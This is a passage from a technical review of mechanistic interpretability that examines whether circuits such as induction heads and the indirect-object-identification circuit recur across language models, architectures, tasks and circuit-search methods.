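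However, homologous parts share an origin but not necessarily a function. The yeast genes PDR1 and PDR3 descend from one gene but respond to different signals. If DistilGPT-2 had copies of the name movers, they no longer move names. Researchers still need to test an inherited circuit by ablation in the new model.

Inherited circuits are also poor evidence for the universality hypothesis. To find out how often a trait evolved, biologists count its separate origins, not the species that have it. By that rule, the box-tracking circuit in Llama-7B and its three fine-tuned versions formed once, while a neuron that appears in all five GPT-2 training runs formed five times.

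## Comparing models of different sizes, families and architectures

A catalog is most useful if its entries also apply to models that differ in weights, size and design from the ones researchers first studied. When two unrelated models contain the same circuit, there are at least three explanations. The models may have learned it from the same training data, their architecture may leave few other ways to perform the same task, or the circuit may be such a good solution that training finds it from almost any starting point. Only the last explanation gives much reason to expect the circuit in a model with a different design and different training data.

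The strongest candidate for a widely applicable catalog entry is the induction head, an attention head that continues sequences from earlier in the same text.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and a few sentences later "Mrs" appears again. "Dursley" is now a good guess for the next word, even if the name never occurred in the training data. Call the two words A and B. Two attention heads in different layers produce the guess:

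1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. B's position now carries the information that A came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second A, an induction head in a later layer gives the most weight to positions that carry information about a preceding A. It therefore attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this. The weight a head gives to B depends only on what B's position and the current position contain, and B's position contains no information about A until an earlier layer adds it.

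To find induction heads, researchers show a model s random tokens, repeat the same tokens, and calculate each head's prefix-matching score,

(1/(s − 1)) × Σ w(s + i → i + 1),

where w(x → y) is the weight the head gives to position y while the model processes position x, and i runs from 1 to s − 1. With four random tokens, the head should attend from position 5 to position 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. If it gives those positions weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is 0.8. The tokens are random so that the model can't have memorized the sequence.

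Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behavior: it attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. They don't require a particular mechanism, and they saw evidence of a different one in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends one place further along. The models they trained themselves can't work this way, because those models don't add positional information to the residual stream. High prefix-matching scores in two models therefore show that the models share a function, but the steps behind it may differ.

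### Induction heads in models of many sizes

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion weights. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer, usually in a narrow window between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this by subtracting the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

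They then changed the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token and the one before it, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models now showed the same jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't improve because they lack this combining step.

Models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the shared timing could come from the data. However, a set of small models trained only on books went through the same change. Other researchers have found induction heads in models from several organizations. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

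The scores don't measure how much a model depends on these heads. In three of the eight models, ablating the best induction head harmed copying more than ablating any of 24 randomly chosen heads. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not significant, perhaps because other heads can do the same job. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage as ablating the head.

### Why training keeps producing them

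Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they could predict when induction heads form without knowing the size of the model. If each training step uses B passages of C tokens, the heads start to form after roughly

573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. The prediction had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, for models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights. Models trained with the same settings should therefore develop induction heads at about the same point, whatever their size.

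Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues trained small two-layer models on artificial text and varied how often a token reappears and how often the same token follows it again. When the same token followed only 10 percent of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens reappeared. When 10 percent of the tokens were reappearances, the heads formed as long as the same token followed at least 30 percent of the time. They also did not form in models trained on natural text in passages of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repetitions.

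*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment that removed the reward for copying without changing the training text. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights and ignored its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, almost a third of the total. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and by the end of training its accuracy at continuing random sequences was 66 percent lower than an ordinary model's. In a shorter run, ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain the result.

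Architecture also affects how many induction heads a model has. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have an extra part that copies directly from earlier text. The rest of the network contains only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size.

These experiments suggest that induction heads are a good way to exploit the many repetitions in human text. Training produces them unless something else already does the copying, so an auditor can expect to find them in almost any transformer trained on long passages of ordinary text.

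The number of induction heads in a model is less informative, because heads descended from the same original aren't independent cases of the same solution. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that began training with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating some of them. Its twelve strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original layers, and ten of the twelve came from just two.

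### What the heads are good for

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without further training. Their evidence was strong for small models without MLP blocks, where removing the induction heads removed almost all of the improvement in prediction between early and late tokens. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. They also found induction heads with broader abilities, including one in the largest model that attended to the right words when translating between English, French and German.

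"In-context learning" also covers few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot learning depends mainly on other heads, called function vector heads. To identify them, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this made the right answer more probable, the head was carrying information about the task.

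In seven of the twelve models Yin and Steinhardt studied, no head ranked in the top 2 percent both as an induction head and as a function vector head. However, heads that scored high on one role tended to score fairly high on the other, so ablating induction heads could also remove some of the function vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations of each kind of head while leaving the top heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads reduced it severely.

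On the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. The two groups' results are compatible because Olsson and colleagues measured the benefit of a longer text, while the other group measured few-shot learning. Kapl and colleagues found the same division of labor in models with up to 3 billion weights. Both abilities depended more on induction heads in their looped models, which run the same layers several times, and in their models with duplicated layers than in an ordinary model.

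Yin and Steinhardt also saw many heads start out as induction heads and later become function vector heads, and they speculated that induction helps function vector heads develop. Şahin and colleagues' results make it less likely that induction is strictly required, because their model with suppressed copying still developed function vector heads. On 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, that model averaged 19.5 percent accuracy, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model scored 15.1 percent. But it could still copy to some extent, so we don't know whether function vector heads would develop without any copying.

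Other results make the boundary less clear. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads". These heads continue abstract patterns instead of particular words, and their outputs resemble function vectors. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating the induction heads of two models reduced their predictions on artificial sequences to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

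A high score can also be misleading. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into the training text of models with up to a billion weights. This made the induction heads more active but didn't consistently improve few-shot learning. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most relative damage to models trained only on natural text, probably because the exercises had spread the copying over more heads in the other models.

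A catalog entry for the induction head should therefore list its function as continuing repeated sequences. If the entry listed "in-context learning" instead, an auditor might remove these heads from a large model and wrongly expect the model to stop learning from examples.

### The same roles in different heads

Most behaviors involve more than two heads. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared whole circuits in Pythia, a family of models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, on four simple tasks, including the two from the DistilGPT-2 comparison:

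| Task | Example | What the model should prefer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | Difference in output scores |
| Pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | Difference in output scores |
| Years | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Numbers above 32 | Difference in probability |
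| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | Difference in probability |

For each model and checkpoint, a program estimated the importance of every connection. It then looked for the smallest set of important connections that could achieve at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

The same kinds of heads appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Induction heads usually formed soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models learned the name task or just before. Later in training, some heads performed their role more weakly or stopped performing it, but performance didn't fall. Tigges and colleagues examined the name task most closely and concluded that the overall algorithm stayed the same when the heads changed. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models, although larger models used more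 components.

An entry that listed roles would therefore last longer than one that listed particular heads, which could go out of date during a single training run. But the same role can have different effects in different model families. Copy suppression heads make a word less likely if it has already appeared and the model is about to repeat it. In GPT-2 they hurt performance on the name task by suppressing the correct name, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one.

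The Pythia models share a design and were trained on the same text in the same order, so this study tests the effect of size while holding data and architecture almost constant. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues roughly predicts the similar timing. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do. Harder tasks may allow more solutions, and a large model could use some that a small model lacks the capacity for.

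### A transformer and a model without attention

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares a more dissimilar pair of models, Pythia and Mamba. Mamba is a language model that has no attention heads. It reads text in order and updates a running summary, called the state, at each token. Just before each update, a small filter called a convolution mixes the token with the few before it.

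Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights and a Mamba model with 130 million. They ran both models on a million tokens and recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature. For comparison, they repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from a different seed, and with new autoencoders for the original Pythia model.

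| Matching the features of one Pythia model to those of | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Even within one model, the average is well below 1, so much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. A new seed lowers it by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.02. The real effect of the architecture is probably slightly larger, because a good match is more likely in a larger pool of features. Mamba has twice as many layers, so the search had about 590,000 features to choose from instead of 295,000. Individual neurons in the two models showed almost no correspondence.

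More than 30 percent of the Pythia features had a match with a correlation above 0.95. These were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word, digit or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, divided into the same tokens, so it is not surprising that both have a feature for the comma. The experiments with randomly weighted transformers also showed that autoencoders can find such simple features even in an untrained network. The complex features are better evidence that the two models learned something in common, but they match less closely.

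Mamba also has an induction circuit, with a structure analogous to the one in transformers. The main difference is that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, when it processes the next token. The convolution causes this delay. The effect resembles that of a previous-token head in a transformer, since both make information about a token available at the next token's position.

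The induction circuit therefore doesn't depend on attention. It doesn't require a particular collection of text either, since Aoyama and colleagues obtained induction heads from artificial text with enough reliable repetition, though shared data could still explain why these two models both have the circuit. The most plausible of the three explanations for this circuit is that it is a good solution to a common problem. The same may not be true of other circuits, few of which have been tested so many times.

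### Features that recur in image models

The older evidence for universality comes from vision. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in four image models with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Almost every photograph contains curves, so detecting them is useful in many kinds of network. But these examples were hand-picked, so they don't show what proportion of features recur.

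Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, tried to measure that proportion. They broke down the activations of many image networks into more than 200,000 dimensions, each a direction along which a network's responses to photographs vary. They gave each dimension a universality score, which is the average accuracy with which they could predict it from the activations of other networks. A score near 1 means the dimension is present in all the networks, though possibly spread over different neurons.

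They did this for 20 networks that differed only in their seed, 19 with different architectures and 9 trained on different tasks, such as recognizing objects or solving jigsaw puzzles. In all three groups, most dimensions scored near 0, but a small number scored very high, even in the deepest layers they tested. The highest-scoring dimensions were also the easiest to predict from brain scans of people looking at the same photographs.

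Networks with random weights also had shared dimensions, because photographs have regular structure that even an untrained network passes on. These dimensions were much harder to predict from the brain scans, which suggests that the trained networks had learned something more. Architecture and task don't explain what the trained networks share, but training data could, because all 19 architectures learned from the same kind of photographs. The match with the brain makes it less likely that the shared dimensions come from a quirk of one dataset, since people learn to see without that dataset. The match could still reflect the general statistics of natural scenes.

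### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the bolder claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They suggested three reasons for this: larger models can reach good solutions that smaller ones can't, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

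Their main measure compares neighborhoods. For each item i, such as a photograph and its caption, it takes the k most similar items according to each model and counts how many are the same:

alignment = (1/n) × Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k,

where N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the two sets of neighbors and n is the number of items. If two models each list ten neighbors for every photograph and agree on four of them on average, the alignment is 0.4.

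Huh and colleagues found that across 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. Better language models were also more aligned with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that the models disagreed about more than eight in ten nearest neighbors. That is still well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbors and about a thousand items. The paper left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

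Gröger, Wen and Brbić made the most direct criticism in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), arguing that some similarity measures rise with the width or depth of the networks even when agreement does not really increase. To correct for this, they built a null model by randomly re-pairing items between models, which preserves each model's own geometry, and measured how high the scores rose by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbors survived. The hypothesis may therefore hold for which items models represent as similar, but not for the overall arrangement.

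Sparse autoencoders allow a similar comparison at the level of features. In *Quantifying feature space universality across large language models via sparse autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from two language models if they were active on the same tokens. They then tested whether the two models arranged the features' directions similarly, ignoring differences that a rotation or similar transformation could remove. The arrangements were much more alike than when features were paired at random, particularly in the middle layers. But they compared models from the same family, such as two sizes of Pythia, so shared data and design could account for much of the similarity.

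Similarities between a language model and a vision model are less likely to come from shared training files. But people write about the things they photograph, so both kinds of data reflect the same world. On this view, we would expect some convergence among any models that learn the world's structure well.

### Why similar representations don't show similar circuits

Two models can represent the same information but compute with it differently. Suppose both have features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and both group cities by state. To find the capital of the state containing Dallas, one model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The other has memorized a direct connection from Dallas to Austin and uses its Texas feature only for other questions.

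Every city would have the same neighbors in both models. An intervention would distinguish the models, because suppressing the Texas feature would make only the first one fail to answer correctly. The difference could matter for model editing. If Texas moved its capital, editing the first model's connection from Texas to Austin would change its answer for Dallas, but the same edit might leave the second model's answer unchanged.

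Mamba and Pythia have analogous induction circuits but almost no matching neurons, so comparing individual neurons would miss the shared circuit.

### Code models that agree on what but not where

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026) compares the same features in two code-writing models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. It examines both models on Python and Rust, which makes it possible to see which results change with the model and which change with the language.

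Wilam tested 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as the "for" loop. For each, one set of prompts used the concept in working code, and another used the same word elsewhere, for example in a comment. If P is the set of neurons active on all the prompts of the first kind and Q is the set active on all those of the second kind, the concept fraction is

|P without Q| / |P|.

A high value means that many neurons respond to the programming concept but not to the word alone.

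The same concepts tended to have the highest fractions in both models. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the neurons were concentrated in different layers. For both languages, the fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. In the circuits for six simple Python keywords, such as "import" and "break", Qwen had many active neurons by layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had few before about layer 10.

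Wilam concludes that the task determines what gets its own circuit, and the model determines where the circuit sits and how it builds up across layers. On this account, different models doing the same task would have circuits for the same things, but the circuits could sit in different places and build up differently.

The agreement on "what" is evidence more about features than circuits, because it shows that both models reserve neurons for similar concepts but not that they connect those neurons in the same way. The agreement may also come partly from the programming languages themselves. As Wilam notes, a concept scores higher when its keyword rarely appears in other roles, which would affect any model trained on ordinary code. This is probably why Rust concepts scored two to three times as high as Python ones in both models.

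The disagreement about where the models process these concepts also needs further checks. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its absolute activation was above 0.5, in both models. If activations grow at different rates across the two models' layers, this fixed threshold could shift the peaks even if the models process the concepts at similar depths. Wilam also ablated the circuits only in Qwen and only on Python. The ablations clearly supported the circuits for four of the seven concepts reported in detail. For "break", removing a random set of neurons had a larger effect than removing the supposed circuit.

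In the same model, a simple classifier could distinguish a concept from its bare keyword with at least 97.6 percent accuracy at all 28 layers. But for the four concepts that passed, ablation had its strongest effect in layers 18 to 21. Finding the information in a layer therefore doesn't show that the model uses it there.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found matching features at about the same relative depth in Pythia and Mamba. The results may differ because Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, while the companies behind Qwen and DeepSeek each assemble their own training data. The two studies also measured different things, so identifying the cause would require training both architectures on both datasets and applying one method to all four resulting models.

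## Comparing circuits across tasks and prompts in one model

Comparisons between models assume that each model has a definite circuit for each task. Researchers can test this within one model by checking whether the circuit changes with the task, the prompts or the search method. A circuit that works for only one type of sentence is hardly worth cataloging, so entries should describe parts that the model reuses. But if every task uses the same parts, readers can't learn anything about a particular task from an entry.

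### The indirect object identification circuit

Much of this research starts from a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary", the indirect object. This is the name task that GPT-2's distilled student could no longer do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behavior to 26 attention heads, which find the names, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left:

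| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | "John" came just before this word |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | The same as the duplicate token heads, by another route |
| Inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
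| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | The names | A lower score for the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Varies | Copying of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Induction heads normally raise the probability of the word that followed the current word last time, which here would be "went", but in this circuit their output indicates where "John" occurred before. A catalog entry that listed only their usual function would omit this use.

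Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates the effect of one head on another. They first looked for heads that directly changed the scores of the two names, then for heads that changed where the first ones attended, and so on.

"Interpretability in the Wild" measured performance as the right name's output score minus the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Replacing the output of everything outside the circuit with averages preserved 87 percent of the difference. But ablating all the name movers reduced the difference by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over.

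A circuit can therefore reproduce a behavior and still be incomplete. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, and either is enough. Someone who found only one could reproduce the behavior perfectly but would have missed half of the mechanism. To detect this, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compared the results:

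incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

where F is the average difference in scores. The incompleteness was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. A search for the worst case, however, found sets with a value as high as 3.09, almost as large as the original difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model couldn't do the task when they ablated all of them after the first layer.

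The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 percent, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

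### The same heads in another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether these heads are also used in other tasks. They used the larger GPT-2 medium and first confirmed that it has a similar circuit for the name task. In their second task, the prompt lists colored objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the color of the pencil.

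Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to control what the mover heads copy. In the name task, the repetition marks a word to avoid, while in the color task, the repeated word "pencil" helps locate the color to copy. The color circuit replaces the inhibition heads with three "content gatherer" heads, which carry information about the question to the end of the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 percent, about what random guessing among the three colors would give. Blocking three random heads made no difference on average.

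The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads between them and share 25, or 78 percent. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover are only in the name circuit, and the three content gatherers are only in the color circuit.

The model got only about half of the color questions right, apparently because its inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colors. When Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. This isn't a practical way to improve the model, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. Part of the gain was almost guaranteed, because the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The better evidence is that the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colors after the change to the inhibition heads, as expected from the name circuit.

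Two tasks can share heads even if the model solves them differently. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that when two tasks both have yes-or-no answers, heads that matter for both may only help produce that kind of answer. The name and color tasks both end by copying a word from the prompt, which could explain why they share mover heads, but not why they also share the heads that detect repetition.

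In 2024, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo reported another kind of reuse in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own activity into the next step. After training on many short tasks, the networks reused patterns of activity over time that perform a computation, which the researchers call dynamical motifs. For example, a network used the same ring attractor, a set of stable states arranged in a circle, for all tasks that involved remembering a direction. In networks whose neurons could only have positive activations, clusters of neurons implemented the motifs, and ablating a cluster harmed performance on some tasks much more than others. Biologists use "network motif" to mean a pattern of wiring, but Driscoll and colleagues identified their motifs from activity.

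### Measuring consistency and specificity

Merullo and colleagues pointed out that GPT-2's circuit for comparing years has almost nothing in common with its name circuit, so not every pair of circuits overlaps. But one unrelated pair is a small control group. Li and Subramani made the comparison more systematically, with six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
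- the name task
- multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in a passage
- easy science questions
- harder science questions.

They used five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a basic and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they paired the prompt x with an altered prompt x′ that had a different answer. They then estimated the importance of every part of the model with a method called EAP-IG:

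score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · g,

where a is the part's activation and g is the average sensitivity of the right answer's log-probability to that activation, calculated at five points between the two prompts. The highest-scoring 10 percent of parts formed the circuit Cᵢ for example i. The task circuit S contained every part that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

Their measure of consistency is

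reuse = (1/n) × Σ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. Suppose three examples have the circuits {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 5, 6}. Only parts 1 and 2 appear in at least half of them, so the three shares are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and reuse is 56 percent.

Li and Subramani then ablated each task circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large set of parts can harm a model, so they also ablated a size-matched control, a random set of parts from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They defined necessity as

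(accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy.

Finally, they measured specificity by ablating the other tasks' circuits:

specificity gap for task A = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit.

They did all this for components and again for individual MLP neurons, and repeated it with a second method for scoring parts, RelP.

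| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components are consistent across examples but barely specific to a task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage than ablating another task's. Circuits made of neurons are task-specific, but they vary much more between examples. Only 3.9 percent of neurons appear in half of the examples, though this is still far above chance. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of all neurons, almost none would appear that often.

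### Why the component circuits look alike

Whole MLP blocks cause much of the overlap. The top 10 percent of Gemma 2 2B's components is about 24, and on average 20 to 24 of those were MLP blocks, whatever the task. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two tasks' circuits could hardly differ. The circuits for logic and names were identical in at least one of the Gemma models. Zeroing that many blocks would probably disrupt almost any task.

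In Llama 3.2 3B, the top 10 percent of components for addition always included all 28 MLP blocks, so no control set from outside the circuit could match its number of MLP blocks. The measured necessity of the component circuits therefore depends partly on how the effect of removing MLP blocks differs from that of removing attention heads.

Finding the same components in two automatically extracted circuits is weak evidence for a shared algorithm, since the circuits for addition and science questions also share most of their components. These results don't show that a small circuit with a known role for each head, like the one for names, is equally unspecific to its task.

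Some components seem to be specific to addition. Li and Subramani ablated components that appeared in the circuit for every addition example but not in the circuit for every example of a given other task. This removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. No other task had a comparable set of components.

The components that all six tasks share could have their own catalog entries. Llama 3.2 3B has 17 of them, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attends to the start-of-text marker. Another attends to the tokens relevant to the task, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in the name task. Recording these general-purpose components once would make it easier to see what each task adds.

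### What varies between examples

Li and Subramani tested whether sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons, and found that the features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3 percent for features and 9.4 percent for neurons in the same model, and specificity was about the same. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

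The finer circuit for the name task lacked this specificity. Ablating the 256 features shared across the task's examples left accuracy at 100 percent, but ablating each example's own most important features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by example.

A model needs different features for "Mary" and "Matthew" even if it handles both names in the same way, so low reuse doesn't always mean that the model solves each example differently. A catalog could treat the name as a free parameter, like the frequencies in the circuits for modular addition. The entry would describe the steps that all examples share and how to find the features for a particular name.

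### Two search methods, two circuits

The search method can affect which components end up in a circuit more than the task does. For one task in one model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Both figures are Jaccard indices, the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits with 40 components each would share about 15 at an overlap of 0.23 and about 29 at 0.56.

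The circuits differ partly because the methods tend to select different types of component. EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks, especially in the Gemma models, and more components from early layers. The methods also produce circuits of different sizes, which limits how much they can overlap. Still, if a catalog mixed their results, readers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks. Each entry should name the method, and only circuits found with the same method should be compared.

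### Circuits that fail on other versions of a task

All these searches combine many prompts into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the prompts require different mechanisms. They scored a circuit C by its faithfulness,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, G is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with activations from an altered prompt in every component. A circuit that works as well as the whole model scores 1.

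In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. When Rai and colleagues mixed the two sets of prompts and searched for a single circuit, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of the original circuits, so the search had apparently merged two mechanisms, which the high scores did not reveal.

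To find out whether a single task can also hide several mechanisms, they wrote different versions of four tasks. Some versions of the name task had three people instead of two, for example, and the box questions asked about objects at different positions in the list. They then tested each version's circuit on the other versions. A circuit failed if it scored lower than the other version's own circuit by more than the noise in the test data. The table covers 136 pairs of versions in three models:

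| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total depends heavily on the box task, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. In one especially large failure on that task, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for the first object in the list scored 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for repeated sequences, however, always transferred, which fits the earlier evidence that induction is an unusually general mechanism.

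Transfer that works in only one direction is harder to interpret. The more successful circuit may contain the other plus some extra steps, or the two mechanisms may overlap only partly. In an earlier study of the name task, Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit reused its components on changed prompts, with additional input connections.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before searching for circuits. Their program groups prompts with similar patterns of important connections, without using task or version labels. It completely separated different tasks and mostly separated the versions in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In the other pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones.

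### Different circuits for one mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied the opposite problem, in which a search finds different circuits for the same mechanism. In their main task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model must output the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data.

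The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, four bands of word frequency and a mixed condition. Three searches for each combination of model and condition gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, goes through a model's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output.

In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and circuits from three searches within one band had an average overlap of only 0.39. Yet a circuit from one search worked about as well on data from another search in the same band as on its own search's data, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

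Makou and colleagues then tested the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit. They started from a core of connections common to all five conditions, added one band's own connections and measured how much accuracy improved:

transfer efficiency = average improvement on the other conditions / improvement on the connections' own band.

In the largest model, adding the connections found for one word-frequency band raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 percent. The lowest transfer efficiency in any model was 81 percent. This suggests that the connections found for rare words don't perform a special computation for them, since such connections should help mainly with rare words. Copying activations between prompts from different bands also worked almost perfectly in all but the smallest model.

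The likely explanation is redundancy. If two connections can do the same job, ACDC can remove either one but then has to keep the other, and slight differences in the prompts determine which one stays. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unreliable.

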